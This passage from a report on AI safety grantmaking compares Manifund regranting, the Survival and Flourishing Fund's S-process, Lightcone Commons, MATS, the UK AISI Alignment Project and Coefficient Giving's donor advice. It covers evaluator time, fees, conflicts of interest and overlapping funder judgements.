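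ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was easier to find. It had about 26,000 subscribers when Becker and Hubinger started funding it in 2023, but ran part-time on $35,000 a year. Becker thought philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared political trouble. The two regrantors gave about $38,000 in total. They contributed by being willing to judge a project that others could see but did not want to fund. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and money from several larger funders, including Coefficient.

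In the 2025 round, a lot of money also went to groups that other funders already knew. Five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. Four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and had received $2 million from the Future Fund in 2022. Together these two groups received a quarter of the round's money. Two of Lightcone's supporters explained that it had trouble raising funds from the usual sources. That can be a good reason to give, but the trouble had more to do with other donors' restrictions or standards than with a lack of staff to find the project.

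Regrantors can also end up waiting for each other, as the funders in Alfrink's account did. Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research. Everyone thought the two groups were obviously good, but each regrantor hoped someone else would pay.

### Friends and conflicts of interest

Regrantors are supposed to use what they know about people, so they will often fund people they know. Hubinger's grant to someone he had mentored is Manifund's best example of the method, but a critic who thinks regrantors favour their friends could easily cite it too. Manifund has said it would rather Hubinger fund his own students than fund MATS, the programme through which he mentored them, because the students have less money and are less visible.

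In 2023, an anonymous critic objected that Chen's partner, Rachel Weinberg, had received a $50,000 budget despite having little experience. Chen replied that he and Weinberg, by then married, were building the website and needed to use it as regrantors. He had told the main donor beforehand. Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but said that making real grants had helped her fix many small problems with the site. She later became one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus. Whether she should have had the budget is still debatable, because the staff could have tested the site with less money.

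In another case, involving more money, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, granted $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication that his own organisation was launching. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who admired the Center could give to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, pointing to an earlier grant of his that he considered similar and that had had more time to show results. That grant was for a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge in AI models, which researchers now widely use to test methods of removing such knowledge. Donors can infer less from a regrantor's approval when the regrantor has a conflict of interest, even if the project is good.

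The choice of regrantors can also keep money within a small circle. Chen and Weinberg admitted that the first group came mostly from the San Francisco Bay Area, and one reader complained that Africa, Latin America and most of Asia were missing. A regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that his location had almost no effect on what he funded. Several people who had received Manifund grants, personally or through their organisations, became regrantors in 2025, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposes more past grantees for 2026. People who have built something good may well be able to recognise others who can, but they know many of the same people, so their grants may not reach far beyond the groups Manifund already funds.

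Publishing the reasons for grants helps outsiders notice such problems. For example, Lauren Mangla's note on her $50,000 grant to Lightcone mentioned that her employer was working with it on new projects. The Future Fund's regrantors did not have to explain their grants publicly. Readers of its update defended the secrecy because applicants might send too many requests to known regrantors or tailor proposals to their tastes. One also worried that every new acquaintance would seem to want money. These drawbacks are real, and some good regrantors may refuse to work in public because of them.

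Nobody appears to have counted how many regrants go to friends or colleagues, or checked whether those grants do worse than others. Manifund has published enough records to attempt the count, though many friendships would not show up in those records.

### Could a regrantor fund something harmful?

When many people can fund a project independently, the most enthusiastic of them decides whether it goes ahead. If ten regrantors each have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fund it. A committee that needs six votes would almost never fund it. This risk is the main reason to keep a central veto.

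The Future Fund's staff stopped some grants that looked harmful or inappropriate, though they saw few such grants. They acknowledged that their caution might also have blocked some good projects. They did not publish how many grants they refused or describe the cases.

The closest example among Manifund's published grants is the $200,000 that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, gave Epoch AI for a new test of advanced AI models. Richardson worried that developers might use the test to make their models more capable, and he could not judge the risk because the details were confidential. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had funded Epoch's other work but not this project, and he wondered whether they valued it less. But he had no evidence that either funder had rejected the project or that it did any harm.

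Funders also turn groups down for reasons unrelated to harm. Adam Gleave, who gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that studies AI risk management, said that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Testing the claim properly would require knowing which projects other funders had declined and why. *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database of more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion from over 700 funders. The database makes it much easier to see who has funded a group, but it doesn't include refusals, and some of its amounts are estimates.

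### How well has it worked, and how far could it grow?

No independent evaluation of either programme seems to exist. Richardson's 2025 review discussed three grants he liked and three he thought were poor fits, but he worked for Manifund and described his views as low-confidence. For its 2026 fundraising, Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past grants and used the ranking to help choose which successes to feature. A few great successes could justify many failures, as they do in venture capital, but a list of successes cannot show whether another funder would have done better with the same money. Manifund could ask outside researchers to assess a random sample of its 331 regrants.

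For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 to each of 15 people with good records and $50,000 to each of 20 others, and could add to the budgets of those who did well. Its list of 34 possible regrantors includes Catherine Olsson, who used to make technical grants at Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Not everyone on the list has agreed to take part. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to regrant it through the platform, while its staff handle contracts and payments.

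Manifund argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation, because it can recruit more regrantors and raise the budgets of good ones without managing more employees. But the 13 regrantors in the 2025 round distributed about $150,000 each. At that rate, distributing $100 million would take about 650 regrantors, several times the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers in the world. Larger budgets would reduce that number, and the Future Fund's experience suggests that some regrantors could use them well. But larger budgets would also push regrantors towards bigger grants to established groups, which Manifund considers a poor use of regranting.

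## Temporary paid evaluators: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

In 2025, twelve part-time evaluators recommended $34.3 million in grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about 17 times what Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away in the round that began that spring. SFF has almost no permanent grantmakers, and Scott cited it to counter Coefficient Giving's claim of a staff shortage. It recruits evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, for a single round and asks each for about 30 hours of work. Software combines their opinions into a list of grants, and the donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, decides how much weight to give each recommender.

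### How the S-process divides the money

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Recommenders state how much value each additional dollar would bring to each applicant. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a group running, while the third $100,000 would only let it grow a little faster. The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating the next sum to the applicant where that recommender sees the most value, given what the applicant has already received.

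Suppose a donor lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, allocate $300,000 each in steps of $100,000. They give each step a score:

| Applicant | Ana's scores for the first, second and third $100,000 | Ben's scores for the same steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 7, 3 | 8, 3, 2 |
| Policy group | 6, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Training course | 2, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab (10). Ben gives $100,000 to the course (9). Ana then gives the lab a second $100,000 (7), and Ben gives the course a second $100,000 (6). On their last turns, Ana gives to the policy group (6) and Ben gives to the course again (4), because the lab's third $100,000 is worth only 2 to him.

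The first row below shows the result. The others show what happens if one thing changes.

| Situation | Lab | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, $300,000 each | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| In discussion, Ben learns that the course could not use a third $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| The donor trusts Ana more and gives her $500,000 to allocate and Ben $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
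| The software averages the scores instead of taking turns | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

In the first row, the course gets the most money even though Ana thinks it is nearly worthless. This is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone moderately likes. Unusual projects therefore have a better chance than they would with a committee, but one recommender's mistake can also get a project funded.

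In a real round, recommenders vote on which applicants to discuss, and they revise their scores until the last meeting ends. The donor scores the recommenders much as the recommenders score applicants, and can adjust the final amounts.

### The 2023 round and Lightspeed Grants

In the second half of 2023, six recommenders worked for two donors, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $21.29 million, but only $9.16 million of it through these recommenders' round.

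Another $9.62 million came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Lightcone Infrastructure ran at the same time with Tallinn as its main donor. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, it had about five evaluators and an application meant to take one or two hours. Its grants ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, and many went to individuals. Because both programmes attracted similar applicants, SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions before setting its own amounts, which kept the two programmes from paying twice for the same work.

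The last $2.51 million had gone out before the recommenders finished, on top of what they thought the recipients should get. It included part of a $1 million grant that Tallinn made on his own to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The rest came from speculation grants, which selected individuals can make from their own budgets before a round is over. SFF pays the difference if the recommenders later favour a larger sum, and the applicant keeps the extra if they favour a smaller one.

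Speculation grants help applicants who can't wait months for a decision, but they commit money before the main evaluation. In 2023, for example, MATS received $885,000 in speculation grants. Lightspeed and the SFF recommenders together thought it should get about $346,000, though the difference doesn't show which amount was right.

### Twelve people and $34 million

For 2025, SFF assigned six recommenders to its Main Track, three to a Fairness Track and three to a Freedom Track. The fund had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million.

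| Who recommended the money | People | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6 million to $12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2 million to $4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2 million to $4 million | $1.80 million |
| Average of all recommenders' scores | None | Not given | $3.58 million |

The Freedom Track moved nearly eight times as much money as the Fairness Track with the same number of recommenders. Recommenders often crossed between subjects, so the difference probably depended more on how much the donor trusted each person than on the track names. In the S-process, a donor can increase the total by trusting the same people with more money.

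The last row comes from a simulated recommender that the fund added to represent the average view. It recommended $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, a group that many evaluators presumably liked but few ranked first. PIBBSS, a research training programme, instead depended on at least one keen recommender on the Freedom Track for most of its money. That track supplied $1 million of its $1,014,000, and the Main Track only $12,000.

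Disagreement among recommenders does not block a grant. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 despite two asterisks beside its name. In the 2023 announcement, each asterisk meant that a recommender wished to publicly disendorse the grant.

Recommenders who know a small field well often work in it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was a recommender on the Main Track when MIRI received a recommendation of about $1.6 million. A different track, the Freedom Track, recommended all but $46,000 of that. Still, recommenders discuss applicants with other recommenders whose organizations may be competing for the same money.

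About $9.7 million, more than a quarter of the total, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the algorithm because their grant was supposed to bring in outside money. The boost rewards groups that are good at fundraising, and it is too large if the other donors would have given anyway. One past applicant with a matching pledge thought donors often would have.

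### Thirty hours and 200 applications

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, has served as a recommender four times. After his first round, in 2021, he noted that most of the money had gone to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism (Mowshowitz, *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*). By 2026, the number of applications had become a more urgent problem.

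The recommenders were each supposed to spend 30 hours on the 2026 round. Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that more than 200 applications remained even after SFF had filtered out groups with no initial endorsement. That left at most nine minutes per application, before any time for meetings. He felt short of time despite having better software than before, detailed notes and previous experience with many of the applicants, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

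Each recommender had to become familiar with all 200 applications but investigate only some of them closely. As Habryka understood it, at least one person investigated each application. If there were twelve recommenders again, their combined 360 hours would allow 1.8 hours per application. Even Open Philanthropy's technical team had far more time for each grant it made in 2025 (at most 18 hours), though it spent part of that time on proposals it rejected.

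Mowshowitz also complained that the procedures made recommenders return to every application several times for little benefit, and split their work into small pieces. He consistently worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, so the dollars-per-hour figures for SFF are rough. In 2025, twelve people working 30 hours each would have recommended about $95,000 per hour, more than twice the estimate for the technical team. If they each worked 90 hours, the figure would be about $32,000. Neither figure includes the time of speculation grantors or the staff who run the process.

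SFF still had good projects to fund as applications increased. Mowshowitz would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had available. Like the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, SFF was short of evaluation time but not staff-limited.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, by another 2026 recommender, called the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. Grants were due in September. The recommender thought the decisions were moderately good and probably achieved more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. If the true figure were 60%, a better system would produce two-thirds more value for the same money. That could justify paying for many more hours of evaluation, though the estimate is one person's guess. Mowshowitz thought the specific complaints were valid but remained positive about SFF overall.

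### What a short evaluation can judge

Nearly all of SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support, which recipients could spend as they chose. This suits a short evaluation because a recommender who has followed a group for years can judge its leaders and past work without checking a detailed plan. Mowshowitz could draw on knowledge from three earlier rounds, but it was little help in evaluating applicants he had never heard of.

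A new technical research programme is harder to evaluate. In 1.8 hours, someone might read the proposal and call a reference, but probably could not check whether an unfamiliar mathematical approach made sense. Recommenders can rely on each other's opinions or ask specialists, who are often the same busy people other funders consult. Recommenders also have little time to help applicants develop bigger plans, the way Jake Mendel helped the founders of Theorem.

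The grants are small enough to limit the damage from a mistake. The 2025 list has just under 90 recommendations, averaging a little under $400,000 each. It includes four of the five groups that Scott thought could each use $10 million: Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The recommendations for these four total about $2.8 million, more than half of it in matching pledges.

The results of speculation grants are a weak test of quick judgements. Individuals had paid out about $6.7 million in speculation grants before the recommenders finished the 2025 round, and only $0.59 million of it was more than the recommenders later favoured. But seven groups on the final list account for all of that excess, so the figure does not seem to include grants to applicants who then received no recommendation. The test also isn't independent, because recommenders mostly saw applicants whom a speculation grantor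 had already backed.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a version of the S-process to other donors through Lightcone Commons, a platform meant for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that earlier versions of the software distributed more than $100 million through SFF and Lightspeed Grants.

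Donors can choose evaluators to follow, bring their own or pick projects directly. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) estimated that donors who already trust an evaluator might need to spend only two or three hours. He suggested about 10 hours for those still deciding whom to trust and 50 for those who want to choose every grant themselves. Lightcone's staff then do the final checks, write contracts and send the money.

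If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one is giving $6 million and the other $2 million, and both want a project to receive $400,000. The first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000. If the larger donor wants to give the project only its first $200,000, they split that part $150,000 to $50,000, and the smaller donor pays the remaining $200,000, which raises its total to $250,000.

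This rule is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other to pay, as Manifund's regrantors did over Timaeus. Donors may still be tempted to wait, because if the larger donor left the project off its list, the smaller one would have to pay the whole $400,000 or leave the project underfunded. Mowshowitz thought that people could game the system somewhat, but that others would notice. By default, donors and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order.

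Habryka also changed several parts of SFF's process:

- Evaluators need not look at every application or attend meetings, so they can concentrate on subjects they know.
- Applicants do not need a speculation grant before evaluators will consider them, and matching pledges get no special boost.
- After the first round, applicants can apply at any time, with decisions every three months.
- Evaluators can recommend groups that have not applied.

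For urgent cases, donors can give chosen people a budget for direct grants, much as in regranting. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 of that award goes back into that person's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. A grantor can therefore support a promising applicant early and recover the money if the next round also funds the project.

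Evaluators can save time by skipping applications. Mowshowitz, for example, planned to ignore most projects outside his main interests. If every evaluator does the same, Lightcone's screening staff may be the only people who study an unusual proposal. Those staff give each application several ratings from one to five stars before evaluators see it. One reader asked whether the ratings would steer money towards the staff's own preferences. Busy evaluators will probably start with the highest-rated applications, so the staff may have considerable influence without making the final choice.

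Habryka runs the platform, recruits its evaluators and serves as one of them, while his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also raises money from some of the same donors. SFF recommended about $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025. Donors can see this connection and disregard his advice, but they still depend on his choice of the other evaluators.

### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors expected to give at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to give about $2 million.

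Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report on the round. The amounts above are those planned in July, and donors were free to change them or leave until everyone had approved the final list. They then had two months to pay, and anyone who didn't would be barred from future rounds.

Lightcone leaves it to donors and evaluators to publish their grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. This protects donors who want to stay anonymous, but makes it harder for outsiders to study how well the system works. SFF publishes most of its recommendations and the amount each track contributed, so outsiders can see that the PIBBSS grant reflected one track's support rather than broad agreement.

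The platform may not be much faster than Coefficient Giving for ordinary applicants. When a reader complained about waits of two to five months, Habryka replied that the average should be about two months after the first round. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the wait to two or three weeks. Evaluators would then have to keep up with a steady flow of applications on top of their other work.

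### Paying evaluators by the dollar

Lightcone adds 5% to the cost of a typical grant, with 2% going to the evaluator and 3% to the platform. On the $400,000 grant above, evaluators would receive $8,000 and Lightcone $12,000. Donors who give very large amounts pay lower rates.

A donor giving $2 million would pay a full fee of $100,000, much less than the cost of hiring one experienced grantmaker. Permanent staff are probably cheaper for a very large funder such as Coefficient, where each grantmaker's salary is tiny compared with the sums they allocate.

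The pay can be generous for the hours involved. If the first round moved $20 million through the seven evaluators confirmed at launch, in equal shares, each would earn about $57,000. Habryka's minimum for a new evaluator's first round was 60 to 80 hours, so the minimum workload would pay roughly $700 to $950 an hour. The minimum falls to 20 to 30 hours in later rounds. Actual hourly pay may be lower because some donors choose projects themselves, some evaluators work for a participating fund and may not take the fee, and many will work far longer than the minimum. Lightcone expects the fees to fall slightly short of industry salaries.

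An evaluator's fee depends on the total that donors allocate through that evaluator, not on the number of grants. Large grants take less work per dollar, so they pay more per hour. Suppose an evaluator will earn $60,000 for allocating $3 million. Three grants of $1 million at 20 hours each would take 60 hours and pay $1,000 an hour. Sixty grants of $50,000 at five hours each would take 300 hours and pay $200 an hour. An evaluator who cares about small projects may still choose them, but for much lower hourly pay.

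The fee also gives evaluators a reason to please donors. Recommending well-known groups may make an evaluator look reliable and attract more money in the next round, while obscure projects may each need an explanation. But donors who can already name the well-known groups have little reason to pay for advice about them, and might value an evaluator who finds something new. Which effect is stronger will depend on how carefully donors read the evaluations, and many will be using the platform because they have little time.

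Lightcone encourages evaluators to explain their choices and debate each other in front of donors. This should expose some weak reasoning. But good writers may look like better judges than they are, and it can take years to learn whether a grant worked. Lightcone could reduce this problem by paying evaluators partly for hours worked, with a bonus if outside reviewers later judge that a grant did well. It already suggests something similar for direct grantors, whose budgets donors can increase after successful grants.

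Mowshowitz said it was strange to spend 30 hours directing sums that could rival his lifetime earnings. He could always spend more time trying to improve those decisions, but he tries to keep most of his time for the writing and research that made him useful as an evaluator. He also worried that people might treat him differently once he had influence over so much money, though this had not happened at SFF.

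The first group of evaluators added few people new to the work. Soares and Mowshowitz had been SFF recommenders in 2025, and Habryka and Caleb Parikh had helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. Soares and fellow evaluator Eliezer Yudkowsky both come from MIRI. Lightcone wanted to recruit more people, including Ajeya Cotra and Scott Alexander, but both had already evaluated grants elsewhere. Even part-time evaluation takes time from other work. Mowshowitz had planned a new edition of his annual guide to nonprofits for 2026, but he reported in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not had time to write it by 1 December.

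## Letting another organisation choose: MATS, the Alignment Project and donor advice

Donors on Lightcone Commons still have to decide which evaluators to trust. They can save more time by giving to an intermediary, an organisation that takes a funder's money and chooses which people or projects to support. They can also join a government-run review, or fund projects that a larger funder's staff have already investigated. These arrangements can let a few evaluators direct far more money, but their mistakes also affect more of it.

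### MATS

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months of research. It began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, probably through its grant to Stanford University listed as "Global Catastrophic Risk Education". The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

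MATS now takes about 100 fellows per cohort and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. The largest cohort so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. At those admission rates, about 1,700 to 3,000 people would have applied for the 120 places.

A funder that wanted to support the same people directly would need close to two investigators' grantmaking time for a year. Reading each application for 15 minutes would take 430 to 750 hours. Investigating the 120 successful applicants for 13 hours each, the low end of Open Philanthropy's 2017 guess, would take another 1,560. The funder could instead spend 200 hours investigating MATS, which would save about nine-tenths of the work.

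MATS and its mentors vet applicants in place of the grantmaker, and they can probably do some of this better, since few grantmakers could test a stranger's coding. Applicants start with a general application that takes one to two hours. Those who pass this stage face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they want to work with.

Mentors also see fellows work before MATS makes its most expensive decision about them, which is whether to grant an extension. MATS bases this decision on the mentor's evaluation and the fellow's research plan. According to MATS, more than 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. Six months' stipend is about $46,000, four times the stipend for the ten-week autumn programme. Alfrink proposed a similar approach in 2021, with short exploratory grants followed by regular conversations.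 But since most fellows get the extension, the main selection still happens at admission.

Later funders can treat a place at MATS as a credential, because the applicant has passed a demanding selection and worked with a mentor who can give a reference. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, went on to lead Apollo Research. In a comment that MATS uses in its advertising, he says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* later listed Apollo among 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million from an industry-backed fund. It is not known whether Hobbhahn's time at MATS influenced that grant. MATS has also begun to supply evaluators, through its temporary places at Coefficient Giving.

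The value of the credential is hard to judge. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active safety startups. A newer MATS figure puts the share working in AI safety or security at 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. It may be lower because the most recent alumni are still looking for jobs, or because MATS counted slightly different kinds of work.

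Neither figure shows what would have happened without MATS. People who can beat more than nine in ten applicants would often have found another way into the field. MATS could learn more by comparing the lowest-ranked applicants it admitted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected. If the two groups did about equally well, funders should be wary of treating a rejection by MATS as a bad sign.

An intermediary also saves a funder little time until it has a track record. In 2019, someone at Open Philanthropy had to back a group of students who had almost nothing to show. Alexander Berger has since cited MATS as an important grantee that did not look like one at the start, and a funder that gave only to established intermediaries would have missed it.

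### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs grant reviews for many funders at once. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to add grants, cloud computing or venture capital. Early partners included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

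Applicants began with an expression of interest of up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on the timeline and results, and 200 on the budget. The UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five, according to the UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). That rule probably favours solid proposals over strange ones, whereas the S-process lets one enthusiastic recommender get a project funded.

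AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the plan and budget over three or four weeks. A separate panel judged the finished proposal, because sponsors might have become advocates for projects they had helped to design. At Coefficient, by contrast, the investigator who encourages a group to ask for more money also recommends the grant.

The UK AISI had used a different method for an earlier set of seed grants on protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI risks. It relied on UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, which recruited outside reviewers.

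| | Earlier seed grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Who chose the shortlist | More than 150 external reviewers | AISI's own team |
| Shortlist | 82 | 101 |
| Projects funded | 20 | 60 |
| Usual size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |

The earlier scheme had about one reviewer for every two applications. For the Alignment Project, AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. Ten people working full-time that week would have had half an hour per application, which is enough to assess 1,200 words and a list of publications but not to check unfamiliar mathematics.

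AISI's fund was short of money rather than evaluators. In late November, Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, reported that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 of them very promising. AISI could not afford to fund them all, and he publicly asked other funders to help fill the gap of £13 million to £17 million.

New partners soon joined, including Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from donors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would affect how many projects AISI could support, but not which ones it chose. That limit matters because OpenAI has a commercial interest in what alignment researchers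 conclude. The arrangement also let OpenAI support dozens of projects without building a grantmaking team.

The total reached £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the successful projects were in eight countries. If the whole sum went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

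The extra £12 million nearly closed the gap Irving had described, but 41 of the 101 shortlisted projects still went unfunded. The panel may have rejected some on their merits, or budgets may have grown while applicants worked with their sponsors.

Even so, a single call produced at least 60 projects that expert reviewers thought worth funding. When Open Philanthropy looked for proposals about a year earlier, Peter Favaloro was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready. AISI may have had lower standards. It also recruited widely from other disciplines and helped applicants improve their plans, so some of the proposals may not have existed before the call.

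Several awards went to established academics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way to make the results of AI training more predictable. Ben Van Roy, also a professor at Stanford, will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

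The rules suited researchers already employed by an institution. A lead applicant normally needed an employment contract with the host institution, so most doctoral students could take part only as collaborators. AISI usually paid monthly in arrears, which is manageable for a university but hard for someone living on savings. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would try to find them a host, but it warned that people without evidence of relevant work were less likely to succeed.

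Yoshua Bengio, one of the project's expert advisers, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the awards. The UK AISI describes the advisers' role as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grantees. It took conflicts of interest into account from the first review, but does not appear to have said how it handled this conflict.

In February, the government expected to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In the meantime, Irving and several members of the team that ran the project left to found Resolution, the research group that received $160 million from Coefficient. AISI has not publicly linked their departure to the change in plans, but losing the people who knew the applications and had improved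 the proposals must have made another round harder to run. Fifteen partners had relied on that team's evaluations, and none could easily take over the work.

### Advice to outside donors

Some donors want to choose their own grants but have nobody to investigate the options. Coefficient Giving's partnerships team advised more than 20 such donors on AI safety in late 2025, according to *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient published under its old name. The team offers help to anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. It compiles a list of grants that fit the donor's interests, helps assess projects the donor has found elsewhere, and introduces donors to experts and pooled funds.

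Advising a donor takes the least staff time when Coefficient has already investigated a project that Good Ventures does not want to fund. The donor can use that work, and the project gets money it would otherwise have missed. If the donor asks for something Coefficient has not investigated, the same busy investigators may have to look into it.

Coefficient says the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Marginal spending means the last and least valuable dollar Good Ventures gives, not its average grant. Coefficient gives four reasons, and some are much stronger than others.

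The strongest reason is that Good Ventures declines to fund some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as those of conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. An outside donor can fund the best of these.

A right-of-centre policy group is also more credible if its funders are right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy is better off with European money. Many of Coefficient's main grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about another dollar without exceeding that limit.

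This matching effect could explain much of the claimed advantage. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal dollar is worth 1, and a dollar given to a particular group is worth *v*. An outside donor's dollar produces *v* directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*, so the total gain is:

*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

A group worth 1.5 times the marginal dollar would give the outside donor a return of 2, and one worth 3 times the marginal dollar would give a return of 5. Groups would therefore not need to be extraordinary to produce returns in Coefficient's range. But there is no matching effect unless the group would otherwise have turned down the Good Ventures dollar. Coefficient has not published its own calculation.

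Another of its reasons is that AI safety is underfunded as a whole. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That may be a good reason to give to AI safety, but it doesn't explain why an outside donor would do better than Good Ventures, which could fund the same known opportunities.

Coefficient also argues that other funders can correct its blind spots. It admits it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical research, and says it was glad AISTOF had been funding some of that work independently. But a donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations will usually share its blind spots, and needs a different adviser to correct them.

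Coefficient points to Longview Philanthropy and AISTOF, which both run funds and advise donors independently of it. Even when grantmakers are scarce, a second investigation of a well-known group is worth the time if Longview sometimes reaches a different conclusion than Coefficient, but nobody seems to have published how often it does.

The estimate also predates Coefficient's rapid growth in 2026. If Coefficient had to accept weaker projects to spend so much more, its marginal dollar is now worth less, and outside donors' advantage would be larger. If other donors have since filled the best funding gaps, that advantage has shrunk. Coefficient also has an interest in attracting partners, so donors should ask how it arrived at the figure for the particular grants it suggests.

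### When many funders share one judgement

Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If three funders investigate it independently, the chance that they all reject it is less than 3%, but it remains 30% if they all follow the same evaluator.

Regranting raises the opposite risk, that one of many independent funders will back something harmful. Sharing an evaluator reduces that risk, so relying on one careful judge makes more sense for work that could do serious damage. Independent opinions are more valuable for an ordinary research project, where the worst likely outcome is wasted money.

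Funders' grantee lists overlap. Of the four groups below, Timaeus and Epoch AI received support from all three sources, and MATS and FAR.AI from two.

| Group | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifund regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $3.5 million | $455,000 | $143,200 |
| Epoch AI | $68 million renewal | Supported other work | $200,000 |
| MATS | Funder since 2019 | Recommended in 2025 | None in the cases above |
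| FAR.AI | A main funder in 2025 | $919,000 recommended in 2025 | None in the cases above |

These groups are prominent, so they probably make the overlap look larger than it is. Independent evaluators should also often agree about a strong group, so overlap doesn't prove that funders copy each other. The clearest evidence of influence comes from Timaeus, whose co-founder credited the regrants with helping it win later grants. The later funders may have used good information sensibly, but if the regrants influenced them, their support is weaker evidence about Timaeus than several separate investigations would be.

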